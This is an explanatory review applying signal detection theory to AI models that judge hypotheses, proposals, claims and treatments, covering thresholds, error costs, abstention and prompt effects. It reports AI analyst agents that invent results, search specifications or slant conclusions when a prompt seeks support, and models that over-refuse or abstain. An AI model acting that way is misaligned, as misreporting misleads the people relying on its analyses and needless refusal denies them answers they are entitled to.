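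For a system that detects 90% of true hypotheses and accepts 20% of false ones, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c is −0.22. Moving its threshold while keeping d′ fixed traces out a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a plot of H against F. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the system accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. With no discrimination it is a straight diagonal, and the better the discrimination, the closer it bends towards the top left corner. The table gives the detection rate at several points on three such curves:

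| False-positive rate | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2.12 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 42% | 75% |
| 5% | 26% | 68% | 91% |
| 10% | 39% | 80% | 96% |
| 20% | 56% | 90% | 98% |
| 40% | 77% | 97% | above 99% |

If the system with d′ = 2.12 becomes strict enough to cut its false-positive rate from 20% to 5%, the share of true hypotheses it misses rises from 10% to 32%. A system with d′ = 3 can have the same 5% false-positive rate and miss only 9%.

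A significance test works the same way, with α as the false-positive rate and power as the detection rate. In the invented heart-rate trial, with 20 people per group and a true effect of 5 bpm, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts power from 49% to 25%. With 80 people per group, power at α = 0.01 is 91%. More data improves discrimination, and better measurements or a better test can too.

Language models show the same separation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested how well two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, judge when to call an external tool. The models had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64 (the average of accuracy on cases that need the tool and accuracy on cases that don't). But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it was needed, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many that didn't need it. An instruction to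 call the tool more readily would probably help gemma-2-9b and harm Phi-3.5-mini.

Dong and colleagues also changed thresholds directly. Adding a fixed vector to the internal activations of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model made it call the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, and its accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Training models to imitate their own altered versions moved the threshold, with no significant change in discrimination. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold.

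Instructions seem to change mostly the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt, and counted refusing an unsafe request as a detection. Every model refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusal than when it emphasised answering, with an average c of 0.30 against 0.55. For a model with d′ = 2.35, that shift raises refusals from 73% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. Differences in d′ between prompt types were small and varied from model to model. The three frontier models were given only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open-weight models.

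*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that grade answers. A longer, more detailed prompt reduced a measure of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Small differences in d′ can be misleading because the formula assumes that both curves have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. When the spreads differ, the calculated d′ changes along a single ROC curve, so moving only the threshold can look like a change in discrimination.

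### The same system on different hypotheses

The mix of hypotheses can make one system look like two. Here the system that detects 90% of true hypotheses and accepts 20% of false ones judges two sets of 100:

| | 60 true, 40 false | 20 true, 80 false |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses accepted | 54 | 18 |
| False hypotheses accepted | 8 | 16 |
| True hypotheses rejected | 6 | 2 |
| False hypotheses rejected | 32 | 64 |
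| Share of claims that are wrong | 8/62 = 13% | 16/34 = 47% |
| Share of refutations that are wrong | 6/38 = 16% | 2/66 = 3% |

The same system looks fairly balanced on the first set but prone to overclaiming on the second, where nearly half of its claims are wrong and almost all of its refutations are right.

The odds that a claim is true equal the odds before the test that the hypothesis was true, multiplied by H/F. For this system, H/F = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. In the first set, the starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the odds that a claim is true are 6.75 to 1. In the second set, the starting odds are 0.25, so the odds that a claim is true are only 1.125 to 1.

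*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied this reasoning to published science and argued that a finding is less likely to be true in fields that test many relationships with little preselection. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics consider some of Ioannidis's assumptions too pessimistic. The arithmetic still matters for an analysis pipeline, which can generate and test hundreds of hypotheses. If few are true, most of the pipeline's claims could be false, even if it did well on a benchmark with many true hypotheses.

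Rates that divide by the number of verdicts, such as the share of claims that are wrong, therefore can't be compared between studies with different mixes of hypotheses. This applies to both VERITAS rates, since one divides by YES verdicts and the other by REFUTED labels. They can be used to compare two systems on the same hypotheses, but not to predict error rates on a different set.

Accuracy, too, depends on the mix of true and false hypotheses. With 90 true hypotheses in 100, the system above is right 89% of the time. Loosening its threshold until it accepts 97% of true hypotheses and 40% of false ones raises its accuracy to 93%. With 20 true hypotheses in 100, the same change lowers accuracy from 82% to 67%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on models that assess damaged buildings, warns that a model can score better on a benchmark with many unsafe buildings just by calling more buildings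 unsafe.

The detection rate is calculated only over true hypotheses and the false-positive rate only over false ones, so the mix of the two doesn't affect either rate. This makes the rates better for comparing studies, as long as the cases are about equally hard. In the heart-rate trial, with α at 0.05, the detection rate rises from 49% for an effect of 5 bpm to 97% for one of 10 bpm. Medical researchers call such variation the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that when a test developed where a disease is common is used where it is rarer, the test typically detects a smaller share of cases and gives fewer false alarms.

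Discrimination and threshold have the same limitation, because both are calculated from these rates. Dong and colleagues point out that c is relative to each benchmark's examples, so comparing a c of 0.5 on one benchmark with a c of 0.2 on another doesn't show which system is more cautious.

### What each error costs

The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let π be the share of hypotheses that are true, and let C₁ and C₂ be the costs of a false claim and a missed finding. The expected cost per hypothesis is:

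(1 − π) × F × C₁ + π × (1 − H) × C₂

*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (Aisbett, 2024) uses the same formula for significance tests. Lynn and colleagues use a version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both H and F. This is worthwhile as long as the findings it saves are worth more than the false claims it adds. The best threshold is the point where the two balance:

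(increase in H) / (increase in F) = (1 − π)/π × C₁/C₂

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which is steep at the strict end and flat at the lenient end. The best point is nearer the strict end when false claims are very harmful or few hypotheses are true. With two normal curves of equal spread, the best c is the natural logarithm of the right side, divided by d′.

A false claim can be the worse error when someone will invest because of it. Aisbett gives the example of a pet-food maker that would manufacture and market a low-fat dog food if a trial showed that it worked better than a high-protein one. Suppose that a false claim does four times as much harm as a missed finding, that half of the hypotheses are true, and that d′ is 2.12. The best threshold is then c = ln(4)/2.12 = 0.65, where the system detects 66% of true hypotheses and accepts 4% of false ones. Per 100 hypotheses,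 its errors do as much harm as 26 missed findings. At the original threshold, where it detects 90% of true hypotheses and accepts 20% of false ones, they would do as much harm as 45.

In environmental monitoring, missing a real effect can be worse than raising a false alarm. Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, note that a false alarm about an industrial project means losing economic opportunity, while a missed effect leads to environmental damage. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best significance threshold detects 96% of real effects and raises a false alarm in 34% of harmless cases.

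The table shows the best detection rate and false-positive rate for several combinations, all with d′ = 2.12:

| | Half of hypotheses true | One in five true |
|---|---|---|
| False claim costs four times as much | 66% and 4% | 40% and 1% |
| Equal costs | 86% and 14% | 66% and 4% |
| Missed finding costs four times as much | 96% and 34% | 86% and 14% |

Having four false hypotheses for every true one moves the best threshold exactly as far as making false claims four times as expensive.

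A model told the share of true cases may not adjust by the right amount. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and told them how common AI texts were. The study tested each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. An ideal judge would shift its odds by exactly as much as the stated odds changed. The original models shifted by less, and most of the trained assistants shifted by more.

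Researchers seldom know how large the losses from each kind of error would be, or what share of hypotheses are true. Aisbett shows that an "optimal" α is sensitive to both, and that one calculated from wrong assumptions can lead to large losses. She proposes testing at several levels and tying each to a different action. In the dog-food case, a result significant at 0.05 might justify telling local vets, one at 0.01 might justify making a recommendation on the company's website, and one at 0.001 might justify manufacturing the product.

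Always using 0.05 is still a choice about how to weigh false claims against missed effects. Mudge and colleagues re-examine a study that compared tadpole numbers in eight lakes that had never held fish and three from which fish had been removed, and found a non-significant difference (p = 0.14). With so few lakes, a test at 0.05 would miss a difference of one standard deviation about three times in four, which makes sense only if a false claim is much worse than a missed effect. A pipeline that returns only YES or NO makes the same choice for all its users without showing it. If it also reports the p-value and the interval, users can weigh the two errors for themselves.

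### A harsher prompt in SoundnessBench

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of prompting models to apply a stricter standard. Twelve models judged 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. The models saw each proposal's hypothesis and experimental plan, but no results, and rated the soundness of the method as high or low. They were judging whether an experiment could test an idea, so approving a bad proposal is a different error from misreading data.

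The reference labels come from the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Papers averaging 3 or more counted as sound (641 proposals), and those averaging 2 or less counted as unsound (458).

The standard prompt asked for a step-by-step assessment. The other, which Ho and colleagues call "aggressive", cast the model as a strict area chair (a senior reviewer) and told it to choose "low" unless there was compelling evidence of rigour. The average results were:

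| | Standard prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals rated sound (H) | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound proposals rated sound (F) | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Difference | 17.8 points | 16.3 points |
| d′ from these averages | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| c from these averages | −1.02 | 0.60 |

The harsh prompt moved the threshold from very lenient to fairly strict but didn't improve discrimination. If d′ had stayed at 0.75, 46% of sound proposals would have been approved at a false-positive rate of 19.9%. Only 36.2% were approved, so discrimination may have become slightly worse.

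The results for individual models show the same pattern. Under the harsh prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly every proposal, so their d′ can't be estimated. Among the other ten models, d′ fell in seven and barely changed in three, and the average fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The harsh prompt could still have changed only the models' thresholds if evidence scores vary more for unsound proposals than for sound ones, but two prompts per model are too few to tell.

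Whether the harsh prompt helped a model depended largely on the model's starting threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 was very lenient under the standard prompt (c = −1.24) and moved close to the midpoint under the harsh one (c = 0.08). Its macro F1, which weights sound and unsound proposals equally, rose from 60.2% to 69.1% even though its d′ fell. GPT-5.4 was already close to the midpoint under the standard prompt, and its macro F1 fell from 69.6% to 29.4%.

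Ho and colleagues checked whether the harsh prompt had caught real flaws that the reviewers missed. They looked at papers that the conference had also selected for a talk or other distinction. The models still rejected 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals.

The reviewers also saw the full papers, including the results, which the models did not, so twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same information as the models, one researcher per proposal. Measured against their labels, the average false-positive rate fell from 64.8% under the standard prompt to 15.0% under the harsh one, and the share of sound proposals approved fell from 91% to about 33%.

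The experts' labels also show how much a score can depend on the share of proposals that are sound. The reported percentages imply that the experts considered only 86 of the 327 proposals sound, or 26%, compared with 58% in the full benchmark. The harsh prompt lowered the average macro F1 from 54.9% to 51.1% on the full benchmark but raised it from 48.9% to 56.5% on the experts' labels, although d′ calculated from the average rates fell in both cases.

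The results also depend on how difficult the cases are. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate under the standard prompt dropped from 77% to 1%. It approved 35.4% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound, whose flaws are presumably less obvious. The benchmark also leaves out papers with middling scores. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* shows that samples of extreme cases inflate accuracy, so the models would probably be even worse at telling sound from unsound work among ordinary submissions.

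A shift in a model's approval threshold can hide an improvement in its discrimination. Within the Qwen3.5 family, approval of unsound proposals rose from 69.0% at 2 billion parameters to 80.8% at 35 billion, which Ho and colleagues describe as larger models becoming more permissive. But approval of sound proposals rose more, from 71.8% to 92.8%, so d′, which measures how well a model tells the two apart, increased from 0.08 to 0.59.

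The reverse happened with ScholarEval, a system that looks up related papers and scores each proposal from 0 to 10. On 350 proposals, with a cut-off of 8, it had a higher macro F1 than either prompt. But it approved 73.3% of sound proposals and 66.0% of unsound ones, a difference of 7 points, while the harsh prompt's difference on the same proposals was 17 points. ScholarEval's higher score therefore seems to come from a more balanced threshold, not from being better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, though these estimates are rough because only 103 proposals were unsound.

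## What happens when a system may answer "uncertain"?

A system that may answer "uncertain" has two thresholds instead of one. It answers YES above the upper threshold, NO below the lower one, and "uncertain" in between. Moving the thresholds further apart reduces wrong answers but leaves more questions open. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) points out that evaluations typically assume a model must give a definite answer, although in science an unsupported conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion.

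### Counting the unanswered cases

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of YES answers that are wrong.

The table applies these measures to 100 invented hypotheses, half of them true. Discrimination is the same throughout (d′ = 2.12), and only the thresholds change.

| | Always answers | Abstains when unsure | Claims only near-certainties | Never claims |
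|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses: YES / NO / uncertain | 43 / 7 / 0 | 33 / 2 / 15 | 8 / 2 / 40 | 0 / 2 / 48 |
| False hypotheses: YES / NO / uncertain | 7 / 43 / 0 | 2 / 33 / 15 | 0 / 33 / 17 | 0 / 33 / 17 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 43% | 35% |
| Selective error | 14% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| False discovery rate | 14% | 6% | 0% | undefined |
| True hypotheses that get a YES | 86% | 66% | 16% | 0% |

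A system that answers "uncertain" when unsure makes 4 errors instead of 14. It also leaves 30 questions unanswered, about 20 of which it would have answered correctly.

The system that claims only near-certainties finds only 8 of the 50 true effects. It still looks the safest, because none of its claims is false and few of its answers are wrong. Counting false refutations would not reveal the problem either, because the system wrongly rejects only two true hypotheses and answers "uncertain" to the other 40.

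A system that never claims anything has a false discovery rate of zero divided by zero. Statisticians often define this as zero, which would put a system that finds nothing at the top of a ranking by false discovery rate. The last row of the table avoids this by counting "uncertain" as a miss. A benchmark also needs cases where "uncertain" is the right answer, such as the hypotheses that VERITAS labels UNDERPOWERED. Otherwise, it will penalise justified abstention.

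Two systems with the same limit on false discoveries can find very different shares of the true cases. In *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) set this limit at 2% for groups of models that check facts. Their method found 71.7% of the true cases (its recall), while simpler methods found 47.4%.

Never abstaining can also cause problems. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied models that debate a question and stop once they agree. This rule never refers a case to a person, and it led to wrong decisions in up to 32.1% of cases. A calibrated rule that refers uncertain cases to people greatly reduced errors among the cases the models still decided, but it required more human work.

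### More checking, more abstention

*Propose, Critique, Falsify* (ICML 2026) examines whether pipelines of several model agents can reduce the false discovery rate of AI-generated scientific claims by criticising the claims and trying to falsify them. It tests five frontier-class models in three domains: checking biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments, and judging whether scientific ideas are new.

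The pipelines greatly increased false negatives. Models answered "Uncertain" rather than risk a wrong classification, a pattern the paper calls "conservatism-as-abstention". These answers left the false discovery rate undefined in many conditions, so the benchmark's main measure could not show whether the checking had helped.

The models erred in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too conservative, while GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all claims as valid and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A model that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims, so about three quarters of the claims in that test were probably false. The rate would be lower on a set with more true claims.

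The paper concludes that pipeline design alone cannot remove these model-specific biases. But GPT-5.4, though permissive in this paper, rejected nearly every proposal under the harsh prompt in SoundnessBench. The bias therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and set-up, and anyone who changes either would need to measure it again.

Iterative self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises its own work, consistently raised the false discovery rate for all the models. A higher rate can mean more false claims or fewer true ones, so the increase alone doesn't show that refinement led the models to make more claims.

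### Definite verdicts on mixed evidence

Models can also abstain too little. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied language models as fact-checking judges. A judge reads a claim with the evidence for and against it, and answers SUPPORTS, REFUTES, CONFLICTING or NOT ENOUGH EVIDENCE. Xu used 285 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, which labels 150 of them as conflicting, 35 as lacking evidence, and 100 as clearly supported or refuted. The judges received the evidence the dataset's annotators had collected, so a poor search could not explain a one-sided verdict.

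One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered REFUTES with an average confidence of 0.96, but the dataset's label is CONFLICTING.

The panel, by majority vote, gave a definite verdict on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%) and on 6 of the 35 that lacked evidence (17%). The reported rates imply that it withheld a verdict on 21 of the 100 clear claims and got the direction wrong on one. So the panel both overclaimed and underclaimed, and nearly all its mistakes were in deciding whether to give a verdict.

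Xu then tried stricter rules for accepting the panel's definite verdicts:

| Rule for accepting a definite verdict | Coverage | Selective error | Clear claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.6% | 31.0% | 78% |
| Average confidence of at least 0.90 | 28.8% | 20.7% | 65% |
| The same, plus a separate check for mixed evidence | 23.2% | 15.2% | 56% |

The strictest rule halves the selective error, but it removes about 22 right verdicts along with about 25 wrong ones. Confidence is a poor filter here because it averaged 0.90 for the unjustified verdicts on conflicting claims and 0.93 for the correct verdicts on clear ones.

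Four newer models, tested individually, gave definite verdicts on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate, but it judged only 68% of the clear claims correctly and called 18% of the clear claims conflicting. The model with the highest rate, gpt-oss-120b, judged 79% of the clear claims correctly.

The problem also appeared on a second dataset, VitaminC-Mixed, which artificially combines supporting and refuting sources. The four models gave definite verdicts on 24% to 38% of its conflicting claims, with gpt-oss-120b now the lowest. When the judges had no CONFLICTING option, majority voting on AVeriTeC raised the share of conflicting claims that got a definite verdict from 84.0% for a single model to 88.7% for the panel, but voting made no difference on VitaminC-Mixed.

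These rates come from a prompt that strongly encourages the CONFLICTING verdict. The prompt lists conditions for using that verdict, tells the model not to reduce a mixed case to one direction, and gives three examples. When Xu replaced this prompt with a short, neutral description of the four verdicts, the newer models gave definite answers on 59% to 64% of conflicting AVeriTeC claims.

The paper is inconsistent about whether false CONFLICTING verdicts on clear claims were rarer under the neutral wording or under the stronger prompt. The first reading fits the other numbers better. GPT-5.6 Terra called 9% of clear claims conflicting under the stronger prompt, and the reported change is exactly 9 percentage points, which would bring the neutral figure to zero. On that reading, the stronger prompt prevented 51 unjustified verdicts from this model but added 9 false reports of conflict, which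 may well be a worthwhile trade-off.

Two of the judges often recognized the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence again, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes and quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a definite verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On clear claims that they had judged correctly, Terra reported a conflict only 7.5% of the time and Sonnet only 11.6%. The other two models did not answer the question reliably enough to interpret. A direct question may also reveal a conflict that the model did not consider when choosing its verdict.

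Xu therefore had the models list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. With gpt-oss-120b, this removed 14 unjustified verdicts and added no false reports of conflict, which is an improvement in discrimination. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 and added 11, which looks more like a shift in threshold.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and people may not agree on which claims are conflicting. Xu began a check in which two reviewers independently labelled 20 claims. One reviewer thought three claims should remain conflicting, and the other chose two different ones. The full check was never completed.

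### A safety score that hides a missing category

An overall score can hide errors on intermediate cases. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. A model has to label the treatment as supported, partially supported, unsupported, or impossible to judge because information is missing. "Partially supported" means that the treatment suits the tumour's genetics but an oncologist should review it first, for example because the patient is very frail.

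GPT-4o with a step-by-step checklist identified 98% of the unsupported treatments. It misclassified all 60 partially supported ones, labelling 31 supported and 29 unsupported, even though its instructions defined the category and gave examples. Ashrafi and colleagues describe all 60 mistakes as "over-refusal", but only the 29 "unsupported" labels are under-claims. The 31 "supported" labels are overclaims because they omit a warning the patient needs.

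This system still had a safety score of 90.1 out of 100. Partially supported cases carry a weight of only 5 points in that score, and any label other than "supported" earns credit for them. The system therefore earned almost half of those points by calling 29 of the cases unsupported, and it lost less than 3 points overall for failing to recognise the category.

The formula gives so much credit for refusal that a system that called every treatment unsupported would score at least 80, higher than the 76.4 GPT-4o scored with a plain prompt.

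Ashrafi and colleagues also built a rule-based program that correctly labelled 93% of the partially supported cases. But its rules, its evidence database and the benchmark's labels share a design, so this result doesn't show how well the program would do on independent cases. When they removed five genetic profiles from the database, the program's accuracy on the 165 affected cases was 47.9%, because it labelled supported treatments as lacking information. Its safety score on those cases was still 91.7.

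The results cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Newer models might handle the intermediate category better, but even experts disagree about when missing information should prevent a judgement. Two oncologists reviewed 50 cases; one agreed with every benchmark label and the other with 34. The second used the missing-information label for only one of the ten cases where the benchmark did.

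### Treating p = 0.05 as a border

Some models answer or abstain depending on which side of 0.05 a p-value falls. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested this with twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asking each version of a question 100 times.

In one question, McShane and colleagues told models that 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B, and varied only the p-value. The models had to say whether another patient from the same population would be more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover with drug A, or whether this could not be determined. All the ChatGPT versions chose "more likely" much more often when the p-value was just below 0.05 than when it was just above. They almost never chose "equally likely" (4 times in about 15,000 trials), so the shift was from claiming a difference to saying that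 the answer could not be determined.

The evidence hardly changes between p = 0.049 and p = 0.051. If nothing was known about the drugs beforehand, the probability that drug A is better is one minus half the p-value, which is 97.55% in the first case and 97.45% in the second.

The invented heart-rate trial, with twenty people per group, shows how little it takes to cross the border:

| Observed difference | p-value | 95% interval (bpm) | Reading with a sharp border |
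|---|---|---|---|
| 5.10 bpm | 0.051 | −0.02 to 10.2 | No effect, or impossible to tell |
| 5.15 bpm | 0.049 | 0.03 to 10.3 | The drug changes heart rate |

It is an overclaim to treat the larger difference as proof of an effect that matters, because its interval includes effects close to zero, and an under-claim to treat the smaller difference as proof of no effect, because its interval includes effects of 10 bpm. A system can defensibly answer "cannot be determined" for the smaller difference, but not if it confidently claims an effect for the larger one. A sharp cutoff also makes two such trials look contradictory when their results are nearly identical.

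The same pattern appeared in questions that needed no statistical inference. One question gave the average survival of two groups of cancer patients, 8.2 months and 7.5 months, and the models had to summarise the result. In 1,566 of 3,000 trials, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the averages were no different, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 770. The models gave this answer less often when each option began with a reminder that it concerned only the people in the study.

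Some models did better when the question asked which drug to recommend and offered no "cannot be determined" option. ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 4 Turbo, for example, consistently recommended drug A whether or not the result was statistically significant. This suggests that the models had been choosing "cannot be determined" because a result was not significant, although asking for a recommendation instead of a prediction may also have helped.

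McShane and colleagues warned the models that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, a principle from the American Statistical Association. The models did no better with the warning and arguably did worse, perhaps because it drew more attention to the threshold.

The newest model in the study, o3-mini from January 2025, still switched its answers at 0.05 on both the prediction and the recommendation. More recent models may interpret such results better. But a pipeline's instructions can impose the same cutoff, as those in VERITAS do, and even a model that handles statistics better would then apply it as a sharp rule.

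Borderline p-values are also unreliable when a language model has labelled the data. *Large Language Model Hacking* reports that the risk of a false positive rose to nearly 70% as the p-value from the correct labels approached 0.05. Near this threshold, small labelling mistakes can change whether a system makes a claim.

Relaxing a statistical cut-off doesn't necessarily make a model's judgements more gradual. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from a table of results, first those with a false discovery rate of up to 5%, then borderline genes with a rate between 5% and 10%. The overlap between each model's borderline selection and the correct one, as a share of all genes in either list, was 47% for ChatGPT, 28% for Gemini and zero for Claude, even though the models returned larger sets than before.

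## How far do instructions and stated beliefs move a conclusion?

The harsh prompt in SoundnessBench told models how strict to be. Other prompts express a belief about the answer or a wish for a particular one. These cues contain no evidence about the data, so a reliable analyst should reach the same conclusion with or without them. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, call this stability "integrity". A test of integrity changes only the wording around the problem, while robustness concerns choices that could legitimately change an estimate, such as the control variables.

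Allen and Peterson simulated prices from 50 hospitals, 18 of them affected by a merger, so that they knew the true effect, and gave the data to 14 models. The models most likely to be right under a neutral prompt often changed their conclusions most when the prompt hinted at a desired result. This may be partly because a model that is usually right has more correct conclusions to lose. Either way, accuracy under a neutral prompt is a poor guide to what a model will conclude for a user who wants a particular answer.

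An instruction or a stated belief can change how a model interprets its results, which analysis it runs, or both. The effect on interpretation is the simplest to study, because an experimenter can keep the results fixed.

### The same results under four instructions

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model four summaries of finished statistics and asked what they showed: a real effect, an apparent effect that a confounding variable could explain, a null result with enough data, and a null result with too little. Each summary came with an instruction to describe the results neutrally, assess them honestly, look hard for anything that supported the finding, or look only for reasons to doubt it. None of the instructions asked for a false statement.

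Each of the 16 combinations had 30 responses. A language model acting as judge compared each response with the correct interpretation. It flagged separately whether the factual conclusion was wrong and whether only the tone had shifted. Each cell below gives the share of responses with a wrong conclusion, then the share flagged for tone:

| | Neutral | Honest | Find support | Find fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
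| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Confounded effect | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| Null result, enough data | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| Null result, too few data | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

When instructed to find fault, the model under-claimed. In 29 of 30 responses, it cast doubt on a real and consistent effect, citing reasons such as the sample size or suspiciously uniform results. The model was partly just following the instruction, which called for a one-sided account, but a reader who saw only the answer would draw the wrong conclusion.

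The instruction to find support did not simply have the opposite effect. With too few data, all 30 responses reached a wrong conclusion. Most correctly declined to claim an effect but then called the result a credible null, a refutation that so small a study could not justify.

Balani and Panda conclude that a confound in the data prevents factual shifts almost entirely. The evidence for this is thin, because all 120 responses in the confound row concern a single summary, whose statistics show a failed robustness check in every group of tasks. Doubt was also the correct answer, so the instruction to find faults was unlikely to cause an error.

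The tone figures also need careful reading, because the judge was supposed to flag tone only when the conclusion was correct, but in the conditions with the most wrong conclusions it flagged nearly every response for both tone and a wrong conclusion. The figures are easier to interpret when the conclusions were correct. When the prompt gave a well-powered null result and an instruction to find support, no response got the conclusion wrong, but 90% were slanted. A check that compares verdicts with statistics would pass all of those responses.

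### Expecting support and asking for it

In most real uses the model also chooses the analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had agents carry out complete analyses of three questions:

- whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players
- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower
- whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely

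All agents working on a question had to estimate the same quantity, the estimand. In the question about referees, this was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The agents chose everything else, including the exclusions, control variables and statistical model, and then declared the hypothesis supported or not supported. "Not supported" included inconclusive results, so that verdict doesn't show whether an agent rejected the hypothesis or reached no conclusion.

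Bertran and colleagues tested four models in 4,946 runs, using five personas (roles or beliefs assigned in the prompt). One persona was neutral, one considered the hypothesis implausible, and one considered it plausible. The other two had instructions to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, one more forcefully than the other.

With the most forceful persona, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher than with the sceptical persona on the TV question, and 66 points higher on the programming question. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, so asking for support had far more influence than signalling that support was expected.

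A separate Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent audited the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results, and passed 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected 21% to 23% of runs from the neutral, sceptical and believing personas, compared with 53% and 57% from the two personas that sought support. Common reasons for rejection included invented results, the wrong estimand, a search through many specifications, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

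The audit caught much of the steering, but more than 40% of the support-seeking runs still passed. Among runs that passed, the support-seeking personas still had lower p-values on the referee and programming questions, and the spread in support rates narrowed but did not disappear. Bertran and colleagues do not say clearly whether the 34 and 66 points describe all runs or only those that passed. Unlike journal reviewers, this auditor could also see the attempts that each agent had discarded.

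Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and it had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. It may have done better work, or the auditor may have been lenient towards analyses that resembled its own. The design cannot separate these explanations.

The agents disagreed even without steering. On the TV question, estimates from runs that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. Human analysts disagree too. When 29 research teams analysed the referee data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

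### A hundred models per agent

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that belief had a much larger effect. They gave pairs of agents personas with opposing beliefs on four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result.

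In each of ten rounds, each agent fitted ten statistical models, reviewed all the results so far, and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its finding. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, which gave 160 reports.

The agents' results on the immigration question can be compared with those of human research teams that had analysed the same survey data. The teams estimated how much support for government welfare changed with each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among the 42 teams with a stated view on immigration, those in favour of it reported effects 0.028 higher, on average, than those against it. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams.

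The gap in statistical significance was far larger for the agents, whose average Z-statistics (estimates divided by standard errors) differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. The agents disagreed slightly less than the human teams about the size of the effect, but they reported their opposing results with much more apparent certainty.

A gap between the two groups in real data could arise because each group finds a different part of a complicated truth. To test this, Miao and colleagues reshuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, leaving welfare attitudes and the other variables unchanged. In the reshuffled data, immigration has no systematic link to attitudes, so belief can influence the result only through the choice of analysis. The two groups still reported opposing effects, 0.008 apart.

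That is two fifths of the gap in the real data. The rest need not reflect better insight on either side, because real data may offer more associations to choose from. The test seems to use a single reshuffled dataset, which will contain some chance patterns. Repeating the test with many shuffles would show how much the gap depends on those patterns. The same method could measure overclaims directly on almost any dataset, since any effect an agent claims in shuffled data is an artefact.

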